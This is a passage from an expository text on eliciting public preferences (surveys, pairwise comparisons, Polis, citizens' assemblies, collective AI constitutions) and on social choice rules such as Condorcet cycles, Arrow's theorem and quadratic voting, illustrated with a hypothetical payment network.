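Statistical weighting, which gives more weight to groups with too few respondents, would not have fixed this. Women ranked privacy first more often than men did, so correcting for the surplus of men would have raised privacy's share. Correcting for country might have lowered it, since fewer than a quarter of Italian and Portuguese respondents put privacy first. The main problem is that people who already cared about digital money had more reason to reply than people content with a bank card, and neither correction would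 deal with that. A random sample of 8,221 people would measure a share to within about one percentage point, but that margin does not apply to volunteers.

A consultation is more useful for discovering concerns than for counting them. Sixteen of the ECB's questions were open-ended, so people could raise problems its staff had not thought of.

### Asking a representative sample

A representative survey questions people chosen to resemble the population. BEUC, an umbrella group of European consumer organisations, and its partners used one for *Free, easy and secure*. In May and June 2025, 10,227 people aged 14 to 74 answered an online questionnaire. Each could choose up to five features from a list of 12 that a new digital payment method might have. Security and reliability came first with 55%, followed by ease of use (53%), low or no fees (49%), refunds after fraud (44%) and privacy (42%).

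That 42% measures something different from the 43% in the ECB's consultation. In the consultation, 43% ranked privacy above everything else, whereas in the survey 42% included it among up to five choices. The results by country also differed. Portugal was among the countries least concerned with privacy in the consultation, but in the survey 52% of Portuguese adults chose it, well above the average.

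A survey takes more work than a consultation, because someone has to find suitable respondents and persuade them to answer. It also collects opinions from people who may not have thought about the subject. Only 11% of adults felt informed about the digital euro, so BEUC asked about digital payments in general. This was sensible, but the answers don't show what people would accept from a central bank. Surveys also let people ask for everything at once. The 87% of adults who said that digital payments should be free for consumers did not have to say what they would give up for it.

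People's answers about privacy depend heavily on how the data will be used. In the survey, 42% of adults were comfortable sharing personal data for checks against fraud and money laundering, but only 26% for commercial purposes and 23% with third parties. In the example network, the shops could accurately cite the fraud figure and the clinics the third-party figure.

The network could survey a random sample of 1,000 customers and estimate the percentage who hold a given view, usually to within about three points. Each service would have to invite its own customers, because a full list of the network's users would be a privacy risk.

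### Do users want decentralisation?

Neither the ECB's nine features nor BEUC's twelve included decentralisation. Respondents could not choose an option such as "no single company can control it", so the results cannot show that people do not care about it. There are hints that some people do. In *Free, easy and secure*, 52% of adults feared losing the choice between payment methods, and 85% of respondents wanted shops to keep accepting cash. These people may not want to depend on one provider, and decentralisation could help with that.

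Designers have often decided for users what they want from a system. In 2012, Narayanan and colleagues tried to explain why so few people used decentralised systems for personal data. In the late 1990s, companies offered to store people's data and negotiate with businesses over its use, but nearly all failed within about five years. New projects with almost identical aims followed, including one whose white paper repeated much of what a failed company had published a decade earlier. By 2012 there were also about 40 decentralised social networks, with few users.

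The paper attributes much of the excessive optimism to people confusing technical features with values. Storing data at home and publishing the source code are features, while privacy, low cost, innovation and benefit to society are values. Often the only way to find out whether a feature serves a value is to watch the system in use.

Designers expected open standards, for example, to let people on different social networks talk to each other. The federated networks of the time all used open standards, yet they worked together poorly, because there were too many standards to choose from and developers had to agree on many details, such as which text formatting a post could contain. People who controlled their own data also had to make more decisions, which many found tiring, and manage software they did not know how to secure. In some designs, friends' computers stored a person's posts, and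 those friends could then see who read the posts.

Low use does not prove that people reject the values, though. Narayanan and colleagues also point to large companies' lower costs and to historical accident, since most of these services began under central control and stayed that way.

More recent movements of users are just as hard to interpret. In *The Activist's Guide to the Decentralized Social Universe*, Légitime and Suresh (2026) describe how millions of people moved to Threads and Mastodon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, and how hundreds of thousands left it for Bluesky within days of the 2024 US election. They see this as a sign that the public is acutely aware of how corporate platforms limit users' freedom. But Meta owns Threads, so people who moved there were still on a corporate platform. Many may have objected to Musk rather than to corporate ownership. Zia and colleagues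 tracked 136,009 people who moved from Twitter to Mastodon. They report in *Flocking to Mastodon* (2023) that people's contacts strongly influenced their moves and that users' own choices pushed the network towards centralisation.

Légitime and Suresh also reviewed research on what activists need from social media, including Indigenous, climate and LGBTQ+ movements. They identified four needs:

- taking part with little money, effort or technical skill;
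- finding people and building a community;
- safety online and offline;
- keeping the group's space running and independent.

Decentralisation is not on the list. It can help with independence, but it often makes taking part harder. Most of this research concerns centralised platforms, so it is indirect evidence about the users of decentralised ones. It suggests that decentralisation can meet the needs of people with particular reason to fear a central operator. There is much less evidence that the general public wants decentralisation for its own sake.

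In the example network, the customers of the 40 small services may not share those services' fear of a dominant operator. Asking them "Do you value decentralisation?" would mostly measure how they feel about the word. Better questions would be how much it would matter to them if their service disappeared for a month, and how many seconds longer they would wait for each payment to prevent that.

### Making people choose between two options

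In a pairwise comparison, people say which of two options they prefer. Each option has some advantages, so choosing one means giving up those of the other. Elsinger, Stix and Summer (2025) used this method in *Consumer preferences for a digital euro* to survey 1,421 Austrians aged 16 and over. Each participant made ten choices between two imaginary versions of a digital euro, and could also reject both and keep their current ways of paying.

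The versions differed in protection against loss or theft, privacy, monthly savings, offline use, and whether the money was on a card or in a phone app. One version might offer a full refund after theft but no savings, while the other offered savings of €10 a month but no refund. From thousands of such choices, the researchers could estimate how much each feature changed the chance that someone would pick a version.

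Limiting losses to €250, instead of letting people lose everything as they would with a stolen wallet, raised that chance by 12 percentage points. Savings of €10 a month raised it by 8 points, and offline use raised it by 4. When there were no savings, people were on average indifferent between a version in which their bank could track payments and one in which nobody could. But about a third of the participants valued more privacy above savings, while the rest preferred the savings.

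| Study | Who answered | What they did | Result for privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB consultation, 2020–21 | 8,221 volunteers | Ranked nine features | 43% put it first |
| *Free, easy and secure*, 2025 | 10,227 people, weighted to match ten countries | Chose up to five of 12 features | 42% chose it, fifth place |
| Elsinger and colleagues, 2025 | 1,421 Austrians, representative sample | Chose between imaginary versions ten times | No effect on average, but strong for about a third |

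The experiment only compared tracking by a person's own bank with no tracking, and people might react more strongly if shops or the government could see their payments. The sample also under-represents people who worry about data privacy, because the 20% or so of those invited who declined to take part tended to worry about it more than the rest. Elsinger and colleagues argue that under plausible assumptions the estimates still hold for the whole population.

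The method suits the dispute over the two cents well, because the network could vary the fee and the number of operators who see a payment. It takes more preparation than a survey, and participants have to concentrate through a series of similar questions.

### When one person's values conflict

A patient with little money may badly want both privacy and low fees. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) examine what happens when researchers force such a person to choose. They imagine someone with several priorities, each of which can favour either option. To get the total evidence for an option, they multiply each priority's weight by how strongly it favours that option, then add up the results.

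Standard methods for analysing comparisons use only the difference between the two totals. Suppose that the patient answers three questions, and that these are the totals:

| Choice | Evidence for the first option | Evidence for the second | Difference | Sum | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide payments, or halve the fee | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.85 | Conflict |
| Blue receipts, or green receipts | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Indifference |
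| Hide payments, or get quicker receipts | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Clear preference |

In this example, a person is indifferent if the sum is below 0.1, because neither option matters much to them. If the sum is higher but the difference is less than a fifth of the sum, the person is in conflict. A standard method would show the same slight preference for hiding payments as for blue receipts, since the difference is 0.05 in both cases. Yet the patient would not mind what colour the receipts were, but would lose something important whether or not payments were hidden.

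People who cannot decide but have to answer may pick at random, favour one side out of habit, or always follow the same priority. Flanigan and Si simulated such people and found that their answers led to large errors by some measures and modest ones by others. Letting the simulated people say that they could not decide considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. It is still unclear how well real respondents can tell conflict from indifference.

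Asking people about one choice at a time can miss what they want, even when they have firm preferences. Suppose the network is investigating two frauds and in each case can open either a patient's record or a shopper's. A nurse wants the two groups to share the burden, so she wants it to open one record of each kind. She cannot give a useful answer about one case alone, because her preference depends on which record the network opens in the other. Averaged over both possibilities for the other case, her preference is zero. An analyst would conclude that she does not care, and might propose a rule that opens the patient's record both times, which is one of the two outcomes she most wants to avoid.

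Flanigan and Si prove that comparing single cases can completely miss the most extreme priorities of this kind, even if the researcher knows they may exist. The Austrian experiment avoided this problem by comparing whole designs, but it did not fully avoid the problem of conflict. Participants could reject both versions, but that meant keeping their current ways of paying, which is different from being unable to decide.

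Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly about their priorities and using these to interpret their choices. OpenAI has tried a related approach. For its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by the Model Spec, the company's published document on how its models should behave. On average, people agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

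OpenAI adopted some of the changes this suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. It acknowledges several weaknesses. All participants had to read English, and nobody asked them whether the final proposals matched what they meant. Participants also judged answers without weighing principles against each other, so they could approve of erotic content without considering children's safety. The 80% figure is uncertain too, because the model that applied the document had already learned from data about human preferences and may have agreed with people for that reason.

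*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same study, published people's reasons. For each request, participants had rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, and could add their own. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context. A participant can rate both highly, which reveals a conflict that a ranking would not show.

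The full collection has around 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, non-conflicting criteria per request. Hitzig and colleagues warn that this version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a test with 982 people, the criteria correctly predicted which of two answers a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They matched the group's ranking in about 75% of pairs. People's stated reasons therefore explain part of what they choose, and they explain group choices better than individual ones.

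### How Polis finds common ground

Researchers decide what to ask in surveys and comparisons, whereas participants on Polis, an open-source platform, write short statements and vote on one another's. They can agree, disagree or pass, but they cannot reply, which keeps arguments from taking over.

Polis first groups participants by their votes alone, so it doesn't need data on who is a patient or who owns a shop. It turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, such as 1 for agreeing, −1 for disagreeing and 0 for passing. A statistical method called principal components analysis finds the two patterns that best capture how the rows differ, and uses them to place everyone on a flat map. People who vote alike appear close together, and a second method divides the map into groups.

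Polis can then look for statements that all the groups support. Suppose 100 people from the example network take part, and the software finds a group of 80 and a group of 20.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody outside a payment should ever see it | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| Two members may jointly open a payment after a fraud complaint | 70% | 80% | 72% | 0.56 |
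| Shops may keep full records for a year | 15% | 90% | 30% | 0.14 |

The Polis score, called group-aware consensus, multiplies together the share of each group that agrees. For the statement about fraud complaints, this is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which is the chance that two people, one picked at random from each group, would both agree. Complete secrecy narrowly wins by simple majority, with 74%, but comes last by the Polis score because nearly everyone in the smaller group rejects it.

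This protects minorities, but it also lets 20 people block a statement that most of the other 80 want. The result also depends on how the software divides people into groups. If 80% of each group agrees, the score is 0.64 with two groups but 0.51 with three.

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that vaguer statements did not win broader support in four sets of Polis data, each with two opposed groups. In some of the data they won less. People can read what they like into a vague statement, but perhaps they want it to answer the question before they will agree to it.

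A list of statements chosen for broad acceptability can still leave out much of what people think. According to *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026), researchers had not previously compared this selection method systematically with others on how well each represents groups in proportion to their size and covers the range of opinion.

### A constitution for a chatbot

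In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to write rules for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 Americans who resembled the country's adults in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They accepted only people who had recently read about or discussed generative AI, because others had submitted confused or irrelevant statements in trials. The participants therefore did not represent Americans who had paid no attention to the subject.

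The organisers supplied 21 statements as examples. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed statements that they considered duplicate, hateful, nonsensical, irrelevant or technically impossible, which left 275. Polis found two groups, but the groups agreed on most things. The median score was 0.70.

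The organisers kept statements that scored at least about 0.72, which corresponds to 85% agreement in each group if both agree equally. They chose this cut-off to give the public list 95 separate ideas, as many as Anthropic's own list of principles. They then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. According to Anthropic (2023), the resulting "constitution" had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with the company's own list. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

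Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a post about the exercise, lists statements that the organisers left out because they lacked enough support in both groups. One said the chatbot should put the common good before individual rights, and another said it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. If the network's customers used Polis, they might similarly agree on limits to what shops may record without getting closer to choosing between D, P and E. To choose, the members would need a rule for combining conflicting rankings.

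To test the effect, the researchers trained two small language models that differed only in their constitutions. During training, a grading model compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better followed a given principle. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, especially on disability and physical appearance. The two models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. Both models' answers to political questions were closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'.

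The public's list evidently changed the model, but nobody directly measured how well the model followed it. Anthropic also thinks it probably made a mistake by training both models on the same requests, because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those requests.

The organisers' choices, from the screening questions to the merging of statements, affected the result. This is probably true of Polis in general. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examines how the software's developer, the organiser and the participants each shaped 119 Polis conversations.

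### Deliberation by a random sample

In the most demanding method, people chosen by lot hear from experts and from those whom the decision affects, discuss the question in small groups and then make recommendations. This measures what people think after learning about a subject, which may differ a great deal from what the public thinks now.

This method is also expensive. France's citizens' convention on climate brought 150 people together for seven sessions in 2019 and 2020 and had a budget of more than €5 million, or over €30,000 per person. A sample of 150 is too small for precise percentages, since chance can shift a result by about eight points. Most people who are invited decline. Organisers can balance those who accept by age or education, but not easily by how much they care about the subject. Organisers also choose the experts, who can influence the outcome.

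Discussion can change people's minds through personal experiences as well as facts. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) cites a study of 65 people in eight groups in which sharing personal experiences had a significant effect on opinions. In the example network, a patient whose employer had learned of their illness from a payment record might persuade more people than any estimate of the risk would. The shopkeepers might learn about a real problem they had missed, or they might come to think a rare event is common.

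Meeting online costs less. *Beyond Polarization* also cites evidence that people deliberating online can be as satisfied, and speak as equally, as those meeting in person. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a worldwide programme that uses AI to moderate and translate discussions among people from a range of backgrounds, and then looks for statements that bridge their differences. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes an assembly to represent all of humanity, independent of both governments and the leading AI companies. Any global assembly faces the problem that ICANN had with its election, since there is no list of the world's people to draw names from.

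Some researchers are testing whether AI agents could deliberate in people's place. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports an experiment with 746 people, who preferred having an agent represent them in a discussion to giving their views to a single AI model. Most, however, preferred to take part themselves. On a scale where 0 is the rating for the single model and 100 is the rating for taking part directly, the agents scored 68 for satisfaction and 82 for fairness. In separate tests, agents had more influence when their instructions made them wordier or less cooperative, so people who know how to instruct an agent could gain an advantage. Prabhu recommends using agents to extend what people contribute rather than to replace them.

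The network could check such agents by comparing their votes with real customers' answers, but it would need to do this separately for each group, because opposite errors can cancel out in the total. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example that can be adapted here. Suppose half the customers are patients and half are shoppers, and 80% of the patients and 20% of the shoppers want to hide payments. If the agents vote as though these percentages were reversed, the total is still 50%.

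## Combining conflicting rankings into one choice

Even if the 100 members of the example network knew what everyone wanted, they would still need an aggregation rule, which turns individual rankings, votes or judgements into one collective result. As before, the 40 small services rank the designs D, P, E, the 35 clinics and charities rank them P, E, D, and the 25 shops and payment firms rank them E, D, P. Different sensible rules produce different winners from these rankings.

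### Every design loses to another

Suppose the members compare the designs two at a time. D beats P by 65 votes to 35, because the shops side with the small services. P beats E by 75 to 25, because the small services side with the clinics. Yet E beats D by 60 to 40. Whichever design the members adopt, at least 60 of them would prefer the same alternative.

This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Each member has a consistent ranking, and the inconsistency appears only when they add up their votes. If every ranking of three options were equally likely, large groups would produce a cycle about 9% of the time. Cycles seem to be rarer in real elections, where voters' views are more alike.

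In a cycle, the order of the votes decides the result.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| D beats P, 65 to 35 | E beats D, 60 to 40 | E |
| P beats E, 75 to 25 | D beats P, 65 to 35 | D |
| E beats D, 60 to 40 | P beats E, 75 to 25 | P |

The design that enters last always wins, so a chair who sets the agenda can choose the winner without breaking any rule. Members who foresee the result can change it by voting differently. Under the first order, the small services get E, their last choice. If they vote for P instead of D in the first round, P wins that round and then beats E, so they get their second choice.

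The members could also use a rule that considers all three designs at once.

| Rule | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality: count first choices | D 40, P 35, E 25 | D |
| Elimination: drop the design with the fewest first choices and transfer its votes | D 65, P 35 | D |
| Borda count: two points for a first place, one for a second | P 110, D 105, E 85 | P |
| Pairwise votes, ignoring the narrowest majority in a cycle | D beats P, P beats E | D |

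ICANN used elimination in its 2000 election. Debian, a volunteer project that develops a free operating system, breaks cycles by dropping the weakest majority, which here is E's win over D. Plurality ignores the fact that 35 members put D last. The Borda count gives credit for second places, and P wins because most members who don't put it first put it second. The fact that D wins under three of these four rules is not a reason to choose it, because a different selection of rules would give a different tally.

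### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and Borda studied particular rules. Kenneth Arrow, while still a graduate student, instead listed what an acceptable rule should do and asked which rules do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for any rankings that people might have.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, but never a cycle.
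3. Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, the result puts it higher.
4. Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose preferences the result always follows.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the order of two options in the result depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining the rankings of two or more people meets all five conditions.

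One proof starts with a rule that meets all the conditions except non-dictatorship and shows that it must have a dictator. A group is called decisive if the result follows its members whenever they agree on how to rank a pair of options, even if everyone else disagrees. The Pareto condition makes all 100 members together decisive. Suppose the 75 small services and clinics are decisive too, and everyone has the rankings in the example. The small services and the clinics both rank P above E, so the result does too.

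Wherever D falls in the result, one part of the decisive group prevails over everybody else on one pair of designs. If D is above E, the small services have prevailed alone, since the clinics and shops both put E above D. If D is not above E, it must be below P, and the clinics have prevailed alone, since the small services and shops both put D above P.

Because of independence, that part would win on the same pair whatever anyone thought of the third design. It can also decide other pairs. Suppose the small services can force D above E, and they rank the designs P, D, E while everyone else puts D last. Everyone then prefers P to D, so the result must put P above D as well as D above E. It therefore puts P above E, whatever the others think of those two. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the small services are decisive by themselves. Repeating the argument on smaller and smaller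 groups of them eventually leaves one member, who is a dictator.

Every rule therefore violates at least one condition. Pairwise voting does not always produce a ranking, and the other rules in the table violate independence. For example, if the clinics moved E from second place to last, they would still prefer P to D, but under the Borda count D would rise from 105 points to 140 and overtake P.

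Critics doubt that independence is worth keeping. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerry Mackie objects that it prevents a rule from using relevant information. In the 2000 US presidential election, a rule comparing Bush with Gore would have had to ignore how voters ranked Ralph Nader, although he was on the ballot. In the example network, a rule comparing P with D would have to ignore that the clinics place E between them, which hints that the clinics prefer P to D by a wide margin.

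People can also give up the first condition if they know that some rankings will not occur. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot arise when an odd number of voters have "single-peaked" preferences, meaning that the options lie along one scale, such as cost, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. With an even number, ties can complicate the result. If the shops ranked P second instead of last, nobody would put P last, and it would beat D by 60 to 40 and E by 75 to 25. There is some evidence that deliberation moves people towards single-peaked preferences, so a discussion between the shops and clinics could end the cycle even if they still disagreed about which design is best.

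Some projects accept a dictator. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, had the final say over it until 2018. Few people would give up the Pareto condition.

Arrow's theorem rules out a method that always turns rankings into a collective ranking on these terms, but the members can still have good reasons to prefer one imperfect method to another. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he took the result as a mathematical proof that populist democracy is impossible.

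### Voting against one's own preferences

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved a related result about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win and the rule has no dictator, a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

Under the Borda count, P leads D by only five points. If 10 of the small services put P last instead of second, P falls to 100 points, E rises to 95 and D wins with 105. The tactic backfires if more than 20 of them use it, because E then wins. The clinics can also retaliate against the original 10. If 11 clinics put E first, E gets 106 points and beats D, which the clinics like least. Each of the three designs can therefore win without anyone changing their mind about them.

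People who propose options can manipulate the count too. Suppose the small services add a slightly worse copy of D, which every member ranks just below the original. With four options, a first place is now worth three points. D wins with 205 points, against 145 each for P and E. Baumeister, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Social Choice*, point out that a standard method of training AI models on people's judgements amounts to a Borda count and has this weakness.

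The theorem doesn't imply that such opportunities are common or easy to find. To find one, a voter usually has to know roughly how others will vote, which is easy in the example network because everyone knows the rankings.

Single-peaked preferences help avoid this problem too. Suppose the members must set a time limit for keeping payment records, and the clinics want 30 days, the small services 60 and the shops 180. If they adopt the median, the limit is 60 days. If a shop asks for 365 days instead of 180, the limit stays at 60 because the shop was already above the median. When the goal is a single number and each member wants the result to be as close as possible to their own figure, few rules work better than the median.

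### One engineer with several criteria

Leaving the decision to one expert does not necessarily avoid Arrow's problem. Suppose an engineer ranks the designs D, P, E for decentralisation; P, E, D for privacy; and E, D, P for running costs. These are the same three rankings the members had, with criteria in place of groups of voters. D beats P, P beats E and E beats D, each on two of the three criteria, so the engineer faces a cycle too.

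The philosopher Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that the two problems have the same structure, and that Arrow's theorem therefore applies fully to engineering design. *Clarifying the debate on selection methods for engineering* (Jacobs, van de Poel and Osseweijer, 2013) restates Arrow's conditions for engineering design. For example, no single criterion should decide the whole ranking, and a design that is better on every criterion should rank higher.

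In *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, Scott and Antonsson (1999) had taken the opposite view, that the theorem is only indirectly relevant to design. Engineers can go beyond rankings if they can compare how much better a design is on one criterion with how much worse it is on another.

Precise measurements are not enough for this. The engineer may know that payments take 60 seconds under D and 15 under P, and that it takes 51 members to control the record under D and 20 under P, but she can't work out from those figures how many seconds of waiting one extra member is worth. Jacobs and colleagues review proofs that an impossibility remains even with accurate scales if the scales can't be compared with each other. If she has an exchange rate between the scales, she can add up the scores and avoid Arrow's result.

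Jacobs and colleagues think that engineers can rarely compare all their criteria with one another. Faster production can't make up for a product that is too weak to use, and some people refuse to trade away moral values such as safety for any gain. Adjusting all the scores to a common scale only hides the problem, because the choice of scale then determines how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another.

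The example compares three designs on four equally weighted criteria. In the first scoring, engineers rate each design from 1 to 5. In the second, they give three points to the best design on each criterion, two to the middle one and one to the worst.

| Criterion | A, B, C rated from 1 to 5 | A, B, C by rank |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
| Safety | 5, 1, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Controllability | 4, 5, 2 | 2, 3, 1 |
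| Revenue | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Total | 14, 13, 11 | 8, 9, 7 |

Both columns rank the designs in the same order on each criterion, but A wins with the first scale and B with the second. If the numbers express only an order, adding them is meaningless. If they measure real differences, the second scale loses information, such as how badly B does on safety.

### Voting goal by goal

The members might try to avoid rankings by voting separately on whether the network must be decentralised, private and efficient, with an agreed threshold for each. Suppose everyone believes the engineers' report that a design can meet any two of these requirements but not all three. Each group then votes for the goals behind its top two designs and against the third goal.

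| Members | Decentralisation | Privacy | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 small services | Yes | Yes | No |
| 35 clinics and charities | No | Yes | Yes |
| 25 shops and payment firms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Votes in favour | 65 | 75 | 60 |

All three goals pass, so the network has adopted requirements that every member knows are impossible to meet together. A body that approves principles one by one can make the same mistake without noticing, because it never votes on whether anyone can carry them all out.

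Legal scholars had noticed a similar problem in courts. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge accepts both points, another accepts only the contract and a third accepts only the breach. A majority accepts each point, but two of the three judges think the defendant is not liable.

Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. They studied judgement aggregation, in which people answer yes or no to logically connected statements, such as the two points and the verdict in the court case. They proved that no rule can do all of the following:

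- accept any consistent set of answers from each person;
- count everyone equally;
- decide each statement only by the answers to it, and in the same way for all statements;
- always give a complete and consistent collective set of answers.

Franz Dietrich and List later derived Arrow's theorem from a result of this kind by treating "D is better than P" as a statement that people accept or reject.

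The members can keep their goals consistent in several ways, each with a drawback. They could take the goals in order and drop any that conflicts with those already accepted, but the order would then decide which goal they drop. They would drop efficiency if they started with privacy and decentralisation, or privacy, which has the most support, if they started with the other two. They could instead require 67 votes for each goal. Three goals cannot all reach 67, because each member accepts at most two, which gives at most 200 yes votes. But only privacy would pass, leaving the other two undecided. They could also vote on whole packages, but they would again have to choose among three options.

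### Scores, weights and quadratic votes

People can give scores instead of rankings. Suppose that members rate each design from 0 to 10, with these results:

| Members | D | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 small services | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 35 clinics and charities | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 25 shops and payment firms | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total points | 525 | 670 | 355 |

P wins because the small services like it nearly as much as D, which their ranking did not show. Totals cannot form a cycle either. But adding scores assumes that a 10 from a clinic means as much as a 10 from a shop. Scoring also gives services a reason to exaggerate. If the small services gave P a 0, its total would fall to 350 points and D would win. Gibbard's proof covers scores as well as rankings, so no scoring rule is entirely safe from this.

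The members could instead let engineers score the designs and vote only on the weights of the criteria. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, describe combining people's values as "a normative and social choice problem, not merely an optimization problem", so no calculation can supply the weights. This method suits choices where people accept an exchange rate between criteria, such as how many cents saving a second of waiting is worth, and fix it before anyone measures the designs.

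Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care about each question. Everyone gets the same number of credits to spend across several questions, and casting n votes on one question uses n² credits, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9. Because each extra vote uses more credits than the last, someone who cares twice as much about one question as another has reason to cast about twice as many votes on it, instead of spending every credit on one favourite cause.

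Suppose each member has 100 credits, and one question is whether shops may keep full payment records for a year. The 35 clinics and charities spend 81 credits each to cast nine votes against. The other 65 members spend 16 credits each to cast four votes in favour. The proposal fails by 315 votes to 260, although it would have passed by 65 to 35 if each member had one vote. The clinics and charities then have less influence on the other questions, with only 19 credits each left.

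In 2019, Democratic members of the Colorado House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which bills should get limited funds first. The method suits such lists, where groups care about different items, but works less well where people can open several accounts. Someone who spreads 81 credits evenly over nine accounts gets three votes from each, or 27 in total, instead of the nine they would get from one account. Allies can cheat in a similar way by agreeing to spread their votes over one another's causes. Giving everyone equal credits also assumes that they all have the same total amount at stake, which a patient with HIV might dispute.

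### Giving each group its share

Proportional rules share the outcome among groups instead of picking a single winner. Suppose the network has 100,000 euros for improvements, every project costs 10,000 and each group supports ten projects of its own. If the network funds the projects with the most votes, all the money goes to the small services' ten projects, which get 40 votes each.

The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each member an equal part of the budget, here 1,000 euros, to spend on projects they support. A project goes ahead only if its supporters can pay for it together. In the simplest version, the rule repeatedly picks the affordable project that costs each supporter the least. The small services can pay for four projects, the clinics for three and the shops for two. This leaves 10,000 euros, half belonging to the clinics and half to the shops, so the members need another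 rule to spend it.

According to Baumeister and colleagues, the method was only a theoretical idea until the small Polish city of Wieliczka tried it in a vote on ecological projects. Other cities then became more open to it. One reason for using it was that well-organised groups had captured large parts of city budgets under the usual rule. The blockchain Polkadot uses another proportional rule to elect the operators who approve its transactions.

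Such rules suit cases where a budget or the seats on a committee can be divided among several goals. Once the members have chosen a design, they could use one to divide engineering work among privacy, resilience and speed. These rules don't suit the choice of design itself, because the members cannot build 40% of design D.

### Answering objections instead of counting votes

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) says it decides by "rough consensus" instead of voting. It has participants but no formal members, so it would be hard to determine who could vote. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, says the chair of a working group should ask who cannot live with a proposal, and why, instead of who likes it. The group should then either change the proposal or explain why the objection does not justify a change. Once the group has properly considered every objection,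 the chair can declare rough consensus even if some objectors remain unconvinced, though they can appeal.

Resnick gives two cases to show that consensus doesn't depend on how many people take each side. In one, 100 people support a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network. If nobody answers the warning, there is no consensus. In the other, a few experts have chosen a well-tested method over one participant's more elegant alternative. That participant recruits 100 people, mostly colleagues, to post messages of support. When the chair asks for their reasons, they have none, so the chair can declare rough consensus for the well-tested method with five people in favour and 100 against.

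This protects the process from people who recruit supporters to add numbers. Chairs sometimes ask people in a meeting to hum for or against a proposal, which avoids the impression of a vote and shows roughly where the discussion should start. Resnick also rejects two common kinds of compromise. In one, someone gives up an objection from exhaustion, without having received an answer. In the other, two people agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, which leaves both problems unsolved.

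In the example network, this process would force the shops to respond to the risk that a payment reveals an illness, however few clinics raised it. It might also lead someone to find a better design. But the process works less well once everyone understands the trade-off and still disagrees. The decision then depends heavily on the chair, who has to judge whether the group has good enough reasons to override the objection.

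A dispute over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, shows the difficulty of combining conflicting rankings. One proposal would let TLS set up its keys using only ML-KEM, a method designed to withstand quantum computers. A "hybrid" alternative combines ML-KEM with an older method, so a recorded conversation stays secret even if one of the two fails. Supporters of using ML-KEM alone point to buyers whose rules require it. Opponents see no reason to give up the second layer of protection.

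In April 2025 the chairs declared rough consensus to take up the proposal, with 23 of 30 participants in favour. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein appealed, and argued in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025) that the chairs had made mistakes in both their procedure and their conclusion. In December the chairs found no consensus to publish the proposal, but in July 2026 they declared that there was one.

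Ivezic (2026) reports in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with proven expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had counted. One chair replied that no particular threshold defines rough consensus and that they would not release a more detailed analysis. Ivezic, a security consultant, finds the decision defensible but criticises the chairs for giving a fraction without explaining it.

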